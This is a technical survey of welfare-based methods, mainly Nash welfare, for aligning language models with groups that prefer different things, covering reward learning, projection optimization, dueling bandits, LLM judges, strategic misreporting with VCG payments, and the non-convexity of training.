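In the Bradley-Terry model, group 1 prefers A to B 62% of the time and group 2 does so 38% of the time, so A wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons. The other two pairs also split evenly. A reward model fitted to the pooled data therefore gives all three responses the same score, and which one the policy favours depends on chance. With a separate reward for each group, the trainer can see that B is the compromise.

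However, a coin toss between A and C also gives both groups an expected reward of 1/2, so the welfare of expected returns is the same for the toss as for B. B ranks first only if the trainer rules out random policies or multiplies the two groups' rewards for each response before averaging.

Pooling does more harm when the groups are unequal. If group 1 makes up 60% of the population, A wins 52% of the pooled comparisons with B and 55% of those with C. The pooled reward model then ranks A first, which gives group 2 nothing. The same happens if the groups are equal in size but group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons.

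Pooling also does not reliably maximize the average reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 units of reward, while 40% prefer B to A by 10. B's average reward is 2.2 units higher, but A wins 57% of the comparisons. People choose only slightly more consistently when they prefer an option by 10 units than by 3, so the pooled data barely reflect the difference in strength.

Some researchers have replaced pooling preferences with explicit welfare functions. Bakker and colleagues (2022) used welfare functions from the isoelastic family to fine-tune language models to write statements that people with different views could agree on. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) learns a mixture of reward models and trains the policy to maximize the lowest of the resulting utilities.

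### Learning a reward for each group

Zhong and colleagues' method uses a fixed set of $n$ comparisons from each of $M$ parties. It describes each prompt and response with a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, which in practice could be the numbers that a pretrained model computes just before its output. Party $m$'s reward is $\theta_m \cdot \phi(s,a)$ plus a constant, which the trainer sets by assumption because comparisons can't determine it.

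The parties share a low-rank structure, $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$. The matrix $U$ picks out $r$ underlying qualities, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, and is the same for everyone. The $r$ numbers in $\alpha_m$ describe how much party $m$ cares about each quality. Comparisons from all parties therefore help the trainer to learn $U$, while each party keeps its own reward. The method has four steps:

1. Fit $U$ and every $\alpha_m$ together, choosing the values that make the observed comparisons most likely.
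2. Build a confidence set for each party, containing all the rewards that are still plausible. The set is narrow where the party's comparisons are informative and wide where they are not.
3. For each policy, compute the Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards in these sets.
4. Choose the policy for which this worst case is highest.

Each party has its own confidence set and all values are positive, so the worst case of the product is the product of the parties' worst cases. Apart from a separate limit on the size of $\theta_m$, party $m$'s worst case is

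$$\hat{V}_m(\pi) - \Gamma\,\big\|\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\,\bar\phi(\pi)\big\|,$$

where $\hat{V}_m(\pi)$ is its estimated value, $\Gamma$ is the radius of the confidence set and $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average of the features that policy $\pi$ produces. The matrix $\Sigma_m$ measures how much the features differed between the two responses in party $m$'s comparisons.

Subtracting this margin also changes how much weight each party gets. Suppose two parties both have an estimated value of 5, with margins of 1 and 3. Their worst-case values are 4 and 2, so the logarithm of the product gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/2. The party with the poorer data unintentionally gets twice as much weight.

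Let $J$ be the true Nash welfare, as a geometric mean, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one the method chooses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

$C^*$ is the largest value of $\|\Sigma_m^{-1/2}\bar\phi(\pi^*)\|$ across the parties. It is high if some party's comparisons carry little information about the responses the best policy would give. No method can guarantee an error below the order of $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$ in every such problem. The same upper bound holds for the average and the minimum, so the bound is not a statistical reason to choose one welfare function over another.

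If the trainer learned each party's reward separately, $d$ would replace the first two terms in the brackets. With 4,000 features, five shared qualities and 1,000 parties, those two terms add up to about 850, so sharing roughly halves the bound, ignoring constants. The benefit depends on having many parties. The theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so in this example each party would have to supply far more than 4,000 comparisons, regardless of the number of parties.

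The guarantee rests on several other assumptions:

- The trainer knows which party made each comparison, and each party's preferences stay the same.
- People answer truthfully, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards that are linear in the features.
- The comparisons cover the relevant responses, and the parties differ enough to reveal all $r$ qualities.
- Policies are deterministic, meaning that the policy always gives the same response to the same prompt.

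In the example with three responses, the last assumption excludes the coin toss and leaves B as the best policy. With many prompts, it no longer does this, because a deterministic policy can choose group 1's preferred response on half of the prompts and group 2's on the rest. Both groups then average 1/2, as they do under the compromise.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, without training a language model. It had three prompts, nine responses and 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate learning did at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two pooled reward models, one of which gave every party equal total weight, stayed well short of the best policy however much data they had. So equal weighting doesn't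 fix pooling when one reward can't represent the clusters. With 24 features and three shared qualities, the first two terms of the bound come to about 38, compared with 24 for separate learning, so sharing can evidently help even where the bound doesn't predict it.

### Preferences that run in cycles

No reward can represent cyclic preferences, so Zhong and colleagues fall back on using the comparisons directly. For each party and each pair of responses, they compute a margin of 1 if the party always prefers the first response, −1 if it always prefers the second and 0 if it is evenly split. They average the margins over the parties and subtract an allowance for uncertainty. They then look for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats on average.

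Suppose three equal parties rank three responses, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The von Neumann winner assigns each response a probability of one third.

This fallback averages preferences instead of multiplying utilities, so it isn't Nash welfare. It also can't single out the compromise in the earlier example. With two equal groups, all the average margins between A, B and C are zero, so every policy is a von Neumann winner, including one that always chooses A. Keeping the party labels ensures only that parties with more data don't get more weight.

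The guarantee for the fallback limits the margin by which any other policy can win to

$$8A\log\Big(\frac{4MSA^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}},$$

for $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, where $C^*$ is now a different measure of how well the data cover the responses. With one prompt, ten responses, ten parties, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C^* = 1$, each party would need more than 800,000 comparisons before this limit fell below 1, the largest margin possible.

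### Reducing a welfare function to weighted sums

The method above requires developers to train a new policy for each welfare function. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) avoid this by turning the problem into a series of weighted sums, which are easier to handle.

Suppose training maximizes a reward $r_i$ minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi_i$ is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. If the weights $w_i$ sum to one, multiplying such policies together gives

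$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta},$$

which is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. A developer can therefore train one specialist model per objective and later combine their output probabilities for any weights, without further training. No such formula exists for the product or the other nonlinear members of the isoelastic family.

Xiong and Singh get around this by defining a target set, which contains every list of rewards whose welfare is at least $c$. In each round, they find the point in the target set nearest to the average rewards so far. The direction from the average to that point gives the weights for the next weighted sum. They then find the best policy for those weights and include its rewards in the average.

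The three policies from the first section illustrate this for Nash welfare. Suppose there is no penalty and the target set contains all pairs of returns whose product is at least 24, the highest possible.

| Round | Weights | Policy chosen | Average returns so far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | P1 | (10, 1) | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.18, 0.82 | P3 | (7.25, 2.75) | 19.9 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.70 | P2 | (6.83, 3.17) | 21.6 |

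The average approaches P2, and the weights approach 0.4 and 0.6, which are proportional to the Nash weights at P2, 1/6 and 1/4. In every round, the weights are proportional to the reciprocals of the returns at the nearest target point, so unlike the ordinary Nash weights, they don't grow without limit when a party's current return is close to zero.

The developer has to choose $c$. If $c$ is too low, the method treats every policy in the target set as equally good. If $c$ is far too high, the nearest target point has almost equal coordinates, so the weights are almost equal too. With a target product of 10,000, the method chooses P1 in every round, just as the plain sum does.

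Xiong and Singh trained specialist versions of Llama-2-7B for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They ran seven rounds and estimated average rewards from 100 prompts. They used a weighted isoelastic welfare function with $\alpha = 0.5$, which lies between the average and the geometric mean. The table shows the distance from the target set for harmlessness and helpfulness, where lower is better.

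Each column is for one pair of weights in the welfare function.

| Method | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.229 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.184 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.971 | 0.666 | 0.078 | 0.707 | 1.153 |
| Combining their outputs with fixed weights | 0.808 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.800 | 1.137 |
| Training on the combined reward | 0.555 | 1.459 | 1.314 | 1.004 | 1.526 |

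For harmlessness and humour, projection did about as well as fixed weights at three of the five settings and better at the other two. The last row is a weak comparison because that method was trained on a different objective from the distance. It combined the rewards for each response and replaced negative rewards with zero, whereas the distance depends on average rewards.

Xiong and Singh also used the minimum as the welfare function and compared projection with max-min RLHF. Projection had the higher minimum reward for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135). They claim that projection performs better overall, but for harmlessness and humour, max-min RLHF had the higher minimum (1.146 against 1.097).

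The method can also serve several groups that value the same objectives differently. Each group has its own weights, welfare function and required level, which define its target set. The trainer can aim for the intersection of these sets, where every group's requirement is met, or minimize a combination of the distances to them. In tests with two groups, projection came closer to the intersection than a variant of max-min RLHF in seven of ten settings. The groups were sets of chosen parameters, not people, and none of the experiments used Nash welfare.

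### Learning while users compare

A system can also collect comparisons while it is in use. In a dueling bandit problem, the system repeatedly shows two options and learns which one each user prefers. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) applies Nash welfare to this problem. It assumes that each user has a favourite that beats every other option more than half the time. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that the user prefers it to that favourite. The favourite scores 1, and an option that never beats it scores 0.

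This gives every user a zero and a unit without an arbitrary constant, but it affects what counts as a compromise. In the example with responses A, B and C, B scores 0.76 for both groups, for a product of 0.57. A coin toss between A and C gives both groups an average of 0.77, for a product of 0.59, so the toss now beats the compromise. This happens because the score in the Bradley-Terry model falls less and less steeply as the reward drops further below the favourite's, so a response that a group hates scores only slightly lower than one it dislikes.

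Learning is also slower than in the usual dueling bandit problem. To find out how an option compares with a user's favourite, the system has to show the favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that over $T$ rounds with $K$ options and $D$ users, any algorithm can lose total welfare of order $T^{2/3}\min(K,D)^{1/3}$. With a single set of preferences, the loss can grow as slowly as $\log T$.

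Both algorithms first run a tournament to find each user's favourite. One then compares every option with every favourite a fixed number of times and commits to the lottery with the highest estimated product. The other keeps exploring at a decreasing rate, so it can correct early mistakes. Both algorithms' losses grow as $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound's dependence on $T$. The upper and lower bounds still differ in how they depend on the numbers of users and options, and on how close any user comes to being indifferent between two options.

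The next table gives results for ten simulated users with random preferences over ten options, averaged over 30 runs. Each user's utility is the total score over the run.

| Measure | Nash welfare, explore then commit | Sum of utilities | A random user's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 110,179 | 113,473 | 100,076 |
| Geometric mean | 107,370 | 103,756 | 98,668 |
| Lowest utility | 70,546 | 47,101 | 73,568 |
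| Gini index | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.088 |

Compared with maximizing the sum, Nash welfare reduced average utility by 3% and raised the lowest utility by 50%. The comparison slightly favours the sum, because its figures come from the better of two algorithms on each measure separately. Choosing a random user's favourite each time did even better for the worst-off user than Nash welfare did, but it had the lowest average utility.

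### Judging how well each person is served

Many developers use a language model instead of people to score responses. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied language models as judges of travel plans for groups whose members have different budgets, diets and interests. A judge that gives one overall score must both estimate how well the plan serves each traveller and decide how much each traveller counts.

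They took 60 plans for two to eight travellers and rewrote each one 55 times without changing its content. For medium and good plans, the variance of the scores across rewordings, averaged over three judges, was 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight. In one case, changing only the order in which a plan discussed three travellers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10, although the judge always gave identical text the same score.

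To separate the effects of estimating satisfaction and estimating weights, Zheng and colleagues asked one judge for both estimates for each traveller. With the judge's weights, the variance rose from 0.61 with two travellers to 0.96 with eight. With the same satisfaction scores and equal weights, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.72. Even so, changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance, so errors in estimating satisfaction were the larger problem.

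The DecomPR method fixes each traveller's weight before the judge receives any plan, giving more weight to travellers whose requirements are harder to meet. It then estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately, using automatic checks where possible, and adds up the weighted results. DecomPR provided the reward for training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, and the trained model was tested on 650 travel tasks.

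| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| DecomPR | 7.07 | 49.8 |

DecomPR also did better than two structured scoring methods, both of which lowered fairness below the starting model's. But DecomPR changed both the satisfaction estimates and the weights. Since no run combined its estimates with equal weights, the results don't show how much fixing the weights contributed.

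Nash welfare would also prevent the judge from changing the weights, because it fixes the formula in advance. But it is more sensitive than a plain average to errors in the satisfaction scores of badly served people. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three travellers have satisfactions of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. An error of 0.05 in the first score changes the plain average by 0.017 and the geometric mean, which Nash welfare uses, by 0.028. With DecomPR's weights, which give this traveller 67% of the total, the same error changes the combined score by 0.033.

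Those weights also give people an incentive to exaggerate their requirements. The second traveller in the example has no strict requirements and gets a weight of 9%. If that traveller claimed the same requirements as the first, the weight would rise to 42%.

### When parties misreport

Nash welfare gives parties a similar incentive. A party can't change the result by multiplying all its reported values by ten, but it can by understating the value of everything except its favourite. Suppose two parties value three responses as follows, with disagreement values of zero.

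| Response | Party 1 | Party 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 40 |

If both parties are honest, the Nash solution is B, and each gets 8. If party 1 instead claims that B and C are worth nothing to it, the trainer maximizes $10p\,(10 - 6p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A, and chooses A five times in six and C otherwise. Party 1's true utility rises to 9 on average, and party 2's falls to 5. If both parties exaggerate like this, the trainer chooses A or C with equal probability, and each party gets 7 on average.

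| | Party 2 is honest | Party 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 is honest | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Party 1 exaggerates | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

If each party can only report honestly or exaggerate, each does better by exaggerating, no matter what the other does. But when both exaggerate, both end up worse off than if both were honest. Rescaling each party's reports to run from 0 to 1 reduces the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. For example, party 1 can report 0.42 for B instead of the true 0.67. It then gets A about one time in seven and B otherwise, for a true utility of about 8.3 on average.

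*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for training on a sum. In its model, groups report their rewards and sizes to a company that fine-tunes one language model for all of them. The company maximizes the groups' total expected reward minus a penalty for changing the model. A group can always gain by understating the value of its least-liked response, whatever the other groups report, unless it likes all responses equally or already values that response at zero. In the latter case, another kind of lie usually works.

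The proposed remedy charges each group for the harm its participation causes the others, extending the standard VCG payment rule. The table of responses above illustrates the standard rule when the trainer maximizes the sum and there is no penalty. With honest reports, B has the highest sum. Without party 1, the trainer would choose C, which is worth 10 to party 2, 2 more than B. Party 1 therefore pays 2 and is left with $8 - 2 = 6$. If party 1 exaggerated enough to get A, party 2 would get only 4, so party 1 would pay 6 and be left with 4.

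In general, the payment makes a group's utility equal to the trainer's objective, measured with the group's true reward, minus an amount that the group can't influence. The group therefore wants the trainer to maximize the true objective, which the trainer does when the group reports honestly. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when the reports contain small errors. Experiments with real language models also gave evidence that groups can gain by misreporting and that the payment counters this incentive.

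The argument doesn't carry over directly to a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the payments would then make people report honestly only if they traded off money against the logarithm of their reward instead of the reward itself. It is feasible to charge companies that share a fine-tuning service, but much harder to charge members of the public whose feedback trains a model.

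Zhong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, but they report a finding by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) that methods of this kind, including Zhong and colleagues' own, can reward lying. Without payments, honesty can reduce everyone's welfare, and Kleine Buening and colleagues also analyse this trade-off.

If the trainer picks a party at random and uses the response that party says it likes best, no party can gain by lying, but every party can end up worse off than with a compromise. In the example above, each party gets an expected utility of 7 instead of the 8 from the compromise. The loss can be much larger with more parties. Suppose each of ten parties values its own favourite response at 1, the other parties' favourites at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. The random procedure gives each party an expected utility of 0.1, a ninth of what the compromise would give.

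## Where trained networks depart from Nash's assumptions

Even if every party reports honestly, Nash's theorem may not apply to a trained network. The theorem assumes a convex feasible set, exactly known utilities and an outcome that has the largest product. Training can violate each assumption, but most of the problems this causes also affect linear weighting or max-min.

### When only a few policies exist

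Suppose only two policies exist, both deterministic, with gains of (9, 1) and (1, 9). Each has a Nash product of 9, so both are maximizers. Nash's symmetry axiom requires equal gains here, because swapping the parties leaves the feasible set unchanged, but neither policy gives equal gains. If the disagreement point (0, 0) counts as an option, it is the only symmetric outcome and the worst one for both parties. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses a similar example to show that symmetry conflicts with Pareto optimality on non-convex sets. Linear weighting with equal weights and max-min also tie the two policies, since both sums are 10 and both minimums are 1.

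Selecting every outcome that maximizes the product satisfies a version of Nash's axioms even if the set of feasible outcomes isn't convex. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) restates the axioms for rules that can select several outcomes at once. Symmetry then requires only that if a rule selects (9, 1) from a symmetric set, it also selects (1, 9). Independence requires that if the set shrinks and some selected outcomes remain, the rule selects exactly those.

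The axioms also imply that the rule maximizes the product of utilities. Independence, efficiency and continuity require the rule to select the top outcomes of some ranking. Changing a party's units adds a constant to the logarithm of its utility, so the ranking can depend only on differences between logarithms. The ranking must therefore use a weighted sum of logarithms, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

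Ties don't matter if a developer only wants to compare finished policies. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses the product this way and requires only that all utilities be positive. But a training run has to end with one policy, and a tiny change in utility can determine which one. If the second policy improves to (1, 9.1), it becomes the only maximizer, and party 1 gets a utility of 1 when it could have received 9.

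A developer can remove this jump by training both networks and choosing one at random for each conversation. The feasible set then includes the line between (9, 1) and (1, 9), and the Nash solution is an even mix with expected utilities of (5, 5). After the second network improves to (1, 9.1), the probability of choosing the first only falls from 50% to 49.9%. Max-min also changes gradually, but the equally weighted sum still jumps to the second network. However, even with randomization, each conversation still gives one party 9 and the other 1.

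As the first section showed, when randomization is impossible, there can also be a policy that the Nash product would select but that no choice of linear weights would.

### Rational bargaining without lotteries

Peitler considers it a fault that allowing a coin toss can change the solution. His central axiom, "no benefit of randomization", requires any outcome selected without lotteries to remain among the selected ones when lotteries become available. The axiom follows from applying the expected-utility axioms to the group, as Harsanyi did. The Nash product violates it, because an even lottery over (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives expected utilities of (5, 5), whose product is 25 rather than 9. Max-min also violates it, but a weighted sum with fixed weights does not.

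The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates it too. In one of Peitler's examples, each party's gain is between 0 and 1, and at least one party's gain can't exceed some limit, say 0.5. Without lotteries, maximizing the product selects (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution that he uses selects (0.5, 0.5), although one party could gain another 0.5 without reducing the other's gain. With lotteries, both rules select (0.75, 0.75).

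Peitler proposes the relative utilitarian solution instead, which maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{m_i},$$

where $u_i$ is party $i$'s gain and $m_i$ is the largest gain it could have had. He proves that this is the only rule that satisfies his axiom along with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, weak versions of symmetry and independence, and a convexity axiom, under which any available mixture of two selected outcomes is also selected if the feasible set is convex.

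For two parties, the proof begins with a set whose best outcomes are $(1, x)$ and $(x, 1)$. Pareto optimality and symmetry select both. Both remain selected when lotteries become available, and by convexity the whole line between them, where $u_1 + u_2 = 1 + x$, is selected too. We can rescale any other feasible set so that each party's best gain is 1. The rescaled set then fits under such a line and touches it, and weak independence selects the points where it touches, which are the points with the highest sum $u_1 + u_2$.

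In the example with three policies from the first section, the relative utilitarian scores are 1.22 for P1, 1.49 for P2 and 1.45 for P3, so the rule selects P2, as the product does. Adding a policy worth (0, 8) raises party 2's largest possible gain from 4.5 to 8 and changes the scores to 1.125 for P1, 1.10 for P2, 1.01 for P3 and 1 for the new policy. The rule then switches to P1 because of an option it doesn't select, whereas the product still selects P2. Peitler's weak independence axiom allows this switch because the axiom applies only if the parties' largest possible gains stay the same. To use the rule, the developer must also find each party's largest possible gain, which may mean training a separate network for each party.

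Peitler argues that people like coin tosses partly for reasons that a theory of bargaining should set aside. They may value a fair procedure, need a way to break a tie or distrust the arbitrator. He excludes the first reason by asking the reader to imagine a secret toss. His argument is strongest for a single decision, because over thousands of conversations an even mix gives both parties about the same total.

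### When averaging models replaces lotteries

For some models, lotteries would add nothing useful. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, consider a single predictor that serves several groups. Let $L_g(f)$ be the expected loss of predictor $f$ for group $g$, $B_g$ the group's loss under a simple baseline such as always predicting the average, and $M_g$ the lowest loss that any available predictor achieves for the group. The group's relative improvement is

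$$\rho_g(f) = \frac{B_g - L_g(f)}{B_g - M_g},$$

the share of its possible gain that it actually receives. The rule maximizes the lowest share, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the baseline as the disagreement point. With more than two groups, it breaks ties by maximizing the second-lowest share, and so on.

Their main geometric theorem assumes that the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters and bounded by a function with a finite average, and that the allowed parameters form a compact, convex set. The set of achievable losses is then compact, and allowing lotteries over models adds no new Pareto-optimal points. Because the loss is convex, averaging the parameters of the models in a lottery gives a single model that is at least as good for every group as the lottery.

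Suppose the correct prediction is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, with squared error as the loss. Tossing a fair coin to choose between predicting 0 and 1 gives each group an expected loss of 0.5, while always predicting 0.5 gives each group a loss of 0.25. The theorem therefore also supports using Nash welfare for such models, because its solution is Pareto optimal and requires no randomization.

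A linear model with one feature shows how the rules differ. Suppose group 1's best slope is 1, group 2's is 4 and the baseline's is 0. If the feature varies equally in both groups, group 2 can gain 16 times as much as group 1. Minimax regret, a common alternative, minimizes the largest shortfall any group has from its own best result. The last two columns show each group's relative improvement.

| Rule | Slope | Group 1 | Group 2 |
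|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 2.5 | −125% | 86% |
| Relative improvement | 1.6 | 64% | 64% |
| Nash welfare | 1.29 | 92% | 54% |

Minimax regret makes group 1 much worse off than the baseline because it compares the groups' losses in absolute terms. The other two rules don't depend on the units of loss, and they keep both groups above the baseline. Moving from a slope of 1.6 to 1.29 raises group 1's gain by 43% and lowers group 2's by 16%, so the product of the two gains increases.

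Han and colleagues found the same pattern in US census data from 2018. They predicted the logarithm of full-time employees' income in each of the 50 states from a single feature (age, education, marital status or householder status) and split the workers by sex or by race, which gave 400 cases. In 26% of them, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Minimax regret gave white workers a relative improvement of −74% and non-white workers 82%, while maximin relative improvement gave both 57%.

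These results support considering each group's possible gain, but they aren't evidence against the product, which would also avoid this failure. Han and colleagues do point out a different disadvantage of the product, which is that a more flexible class of models can leave a group worse off even if the other groups' best possible results haven't changed.

Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because even a loss that is convex in a network's output usually isn't convex in its parameters. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ returns the input unchanged when $(a, b)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. Averaging these two settings gives $(0, 0)$, which makes the network always return zero.

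A second version of the theorem requires a convex and compact set of functions instead. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the functions computable by networks of a fixed size don't form a convex set for any activation function in common use. (An activation function is the nonlinear step in each unit of the network.)

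Compactness can fail too. For some target functions, networks can keep getting closer only if their weights grow without limit, so a best network may not exist. Petersen and colleagues show that limiting the size of the weights makes the set closed, which removes this problem but doesn't make the set convex. A network twice as wide could average two networks' outputs by running them side by side, but the set of wider networks would also be non-convex.

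The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a deep network that doesn't meet them may still offer a set of trade-offs that lotteries can't improve. Han and colleagues leave open what happens in models with more parameters than the data can determine.

### Where training stops

*Nash-Bargaining-Based Models for Matching Markets* (2021) points out that if the feasible set is convex, finding Nash's solution means maximizing a concave function over a convex domain. Any local maximum is then global. Optimizing a network's parameters is rarely a problem of this kind. *Gap Detection* (2026), which ranks vectors by the product of two scores, gives a simple reason. The logarithm of the product is concave wherever both scores are positive, but the search is limited to vectors of length one. These form a sphere, which isn't convex, so the paper doesn't claim that its search finds the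 same optimum from every starting point.

A policy with one parameter is enough to produce two local maxima. Suppose a system acts twice and can't tell the two occasions apart, so it must choose action A with the same probability $p$ both times and action B otherwise. Choosing A twice gives the parties (6, 3), choosing B twice gives (3, 6), and mixing the two gives them nothing. The disagreement point is zero, and the expected returns are

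$$J_1 = 6p^2 + 3(1-p)^2, \qquad J_2 = 3p^2 + 6(1-p)^2.$$

The product is 18 at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, but only about 5.1 at $p = 0.5$. If training starts with $p$ just above 0.5, it ends at A and party 1 gets twice as much as party 2. Starting just below 0.5 reverses the shares. The parties' interests are symmetric, so only the starting point determines who gains more.

Pareto optimality can also fail. Suppose choosing B twice gives (7, 8) instead, which is better for both parties than (6, 3). If training starts with $p$ above about 0.64, it still ends at (6, 3), because a slightly higher probability of B mostly produces more mismatches. A policy with the largest possible product can't be dominated, since the dominating policy would have a larger product, but a local maximum is only guaranteed to be at least as good as nearby policies. The convergence theorems for Nash-MTL don't exclude this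 outcome, since they guarantee only a Pareto stationary point.

Linear weighting and max-min have the same fault. With (7, 8) available, training on the equally weighted sum ends at (6, 3) if $p$ starts above 0.625, and training on the minimum ends there if $p$ starts above about 0.73. Training on the minimum can do even worse in the original version with (3, 6). If $p$ starts between 1/3 and 2/3, it ends at 0.5, where both parties get 2.25, although either pure choice would give each of them at least 3.

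Serrano and Shimomura (1998), in *Beyond Nash bargaining theory*, partially defend local solutions. They adapt Nash's axioms to non-convex problems and get a set of solutions that needn't be global maxima. These are efficient outcomes where the product is critical (level to first order) for each pair of parties. This could justify accepting either (6, 3) or (3, 6) in the symmetric example, but not (6, 3) when (7, 8) is available.

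Scale invariance still holds under local optimization if the trainer maximizes the logarithm of the product. Multiplying one party's returns and disagreement value by ten then only adds a constant to the objective, so the gradients and the training path stay the same. With a fixed weighted sum or the minimum, a change of units can alter the path and the result.

### Options that change the path

Nash's fourth axiom also assumes that a solution depends only on which outcomes are available, not on how training reaches them. This assumption can fail. Suppose five policies stand in a row, and the trainer can only move to a neighbouring policy. It starts at the third and keeps moving to the neighbour with the higher product until no move would increase the product.

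| Policy | Returns | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 4) | 24 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 12 |
| 3 (start) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 16 |
| 5 | (5, 6) | 30 |

The trainer moves to policy 4 and then to policy 5. If a safety filter blocks policy 4, policy 5 is still available and still has the largest product, so by the axiom it should remain the solution. But the trainer can no longer reach it by small steps. It moves to policy 2 instead and ends at policy 1, which gives party 2 less than policy 5 would.

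Training on the sum or the minimum would follow the same two paths. All three rules satisfy the axiom when training reaches the global maximum, but can violate it when training stops at a local maximum.

In a real network, adding a task, removing some training data or blocking a type of response could have this effect. The earlier language-model results fit this account, because the same rewards reduced accuracy in some models but not in others. They don't prove it, since different models also have different feasible sets.

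A developer can reduce these problems by training from several starting points and keeping the run with the highest product. This makes a poor local maximum less likely but doesn't guarantee finding the global one, and it takes several times as much compute.

### When the trainer only has estimates

Nash assumed that the parties know each other's utilities exactly. A trainer has to estimate them, and the product magnifies errors for parties with small gains. Suppose a party's true gain is 0.1 and the estimate may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. The correct weight on the party's gradient is the reciprocal of its gain, 10, but the estimated weight can range from 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 to 1/0.05 = 20. For a party with a true gain of 1, the same error changes the weight by only about 5%. An error in the disagreement value has the same effect as an error in the return.

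The error in the final outcome is usually smaller than the error in the weight. Suppose party 1 can gain any amount $x$ up to 0.2, and party 2 then gains $1 - 5x$. The Nash solution is (0.1, 0.5). If the trainer overestimates all of party 1's gains by 0.05, it chooses (0.075, 0.625). If it underestimates them by 0.05, it chooses (0.125, 0.375). Party 1's true gain is 25% too low in the first case and 25% too high in the second, so party 1 benefits when its gains are underestimated.

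A constant error like this doesn't affect linear weighting's choice of policy, because it adds the same amount to every policy's score. Max-min, however, would give party 1 between 0.158 and 0.175 instead of the correct 0.167. An error in party 1's units can distort both of these rules but doesn't affect the product.

An error that stretches some differences and compresses others can change which option the product selects, as in the earlier DiBS example. It can also change the results of the other rules. Zhang and Zhang (2008), in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*, give an example in which two people divide a cake. A's utility is the percentage A receives, and B's is the square of B's percentage. Taking the square root of B's utility preserves B's ranking of the divisions but changes the recommended division. They give the results for the product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky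 solution, and the results for the other two rules follow from the same utilities.

| Rule | B's share, squared utility | B's share, after the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 66.7% | 50% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8% | 50% |
| Minimum | 9.5% | 50% |
| Sum | 100% | any share |

The shape of B's utility matters because it represents B's attitude to risk. Zhang and Zhang also cite Lloyd Shapley's 1969 proof that, with two parties, no rule based only on the parties' rankings can always give both a gain within Nash's framework. DiBS avoids this result by also using distances between outcomes. So a trainer needs more than rankings, but ordinary comparisons of responses don't ask people to choose between gambles. In a reward model, the sizes of the differences between rewards come from an assumption about how reward affects the chance of choosing a response.

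### Optimizing against the errors

Training turns these random errors into a bias toward overestimates. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and for each one the estimate of party 1's gain is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The trainer keeps the policy with the best score. The chance that all ten estimates are too low is about one in a thousand, so the trainer almost always keeps a policy whose estimate is too high. The weight on party 1 ends up near 6.7 rather than 20. A party whose reward model is easy to exploit therefore gets too little help, because its gain is overestimated.

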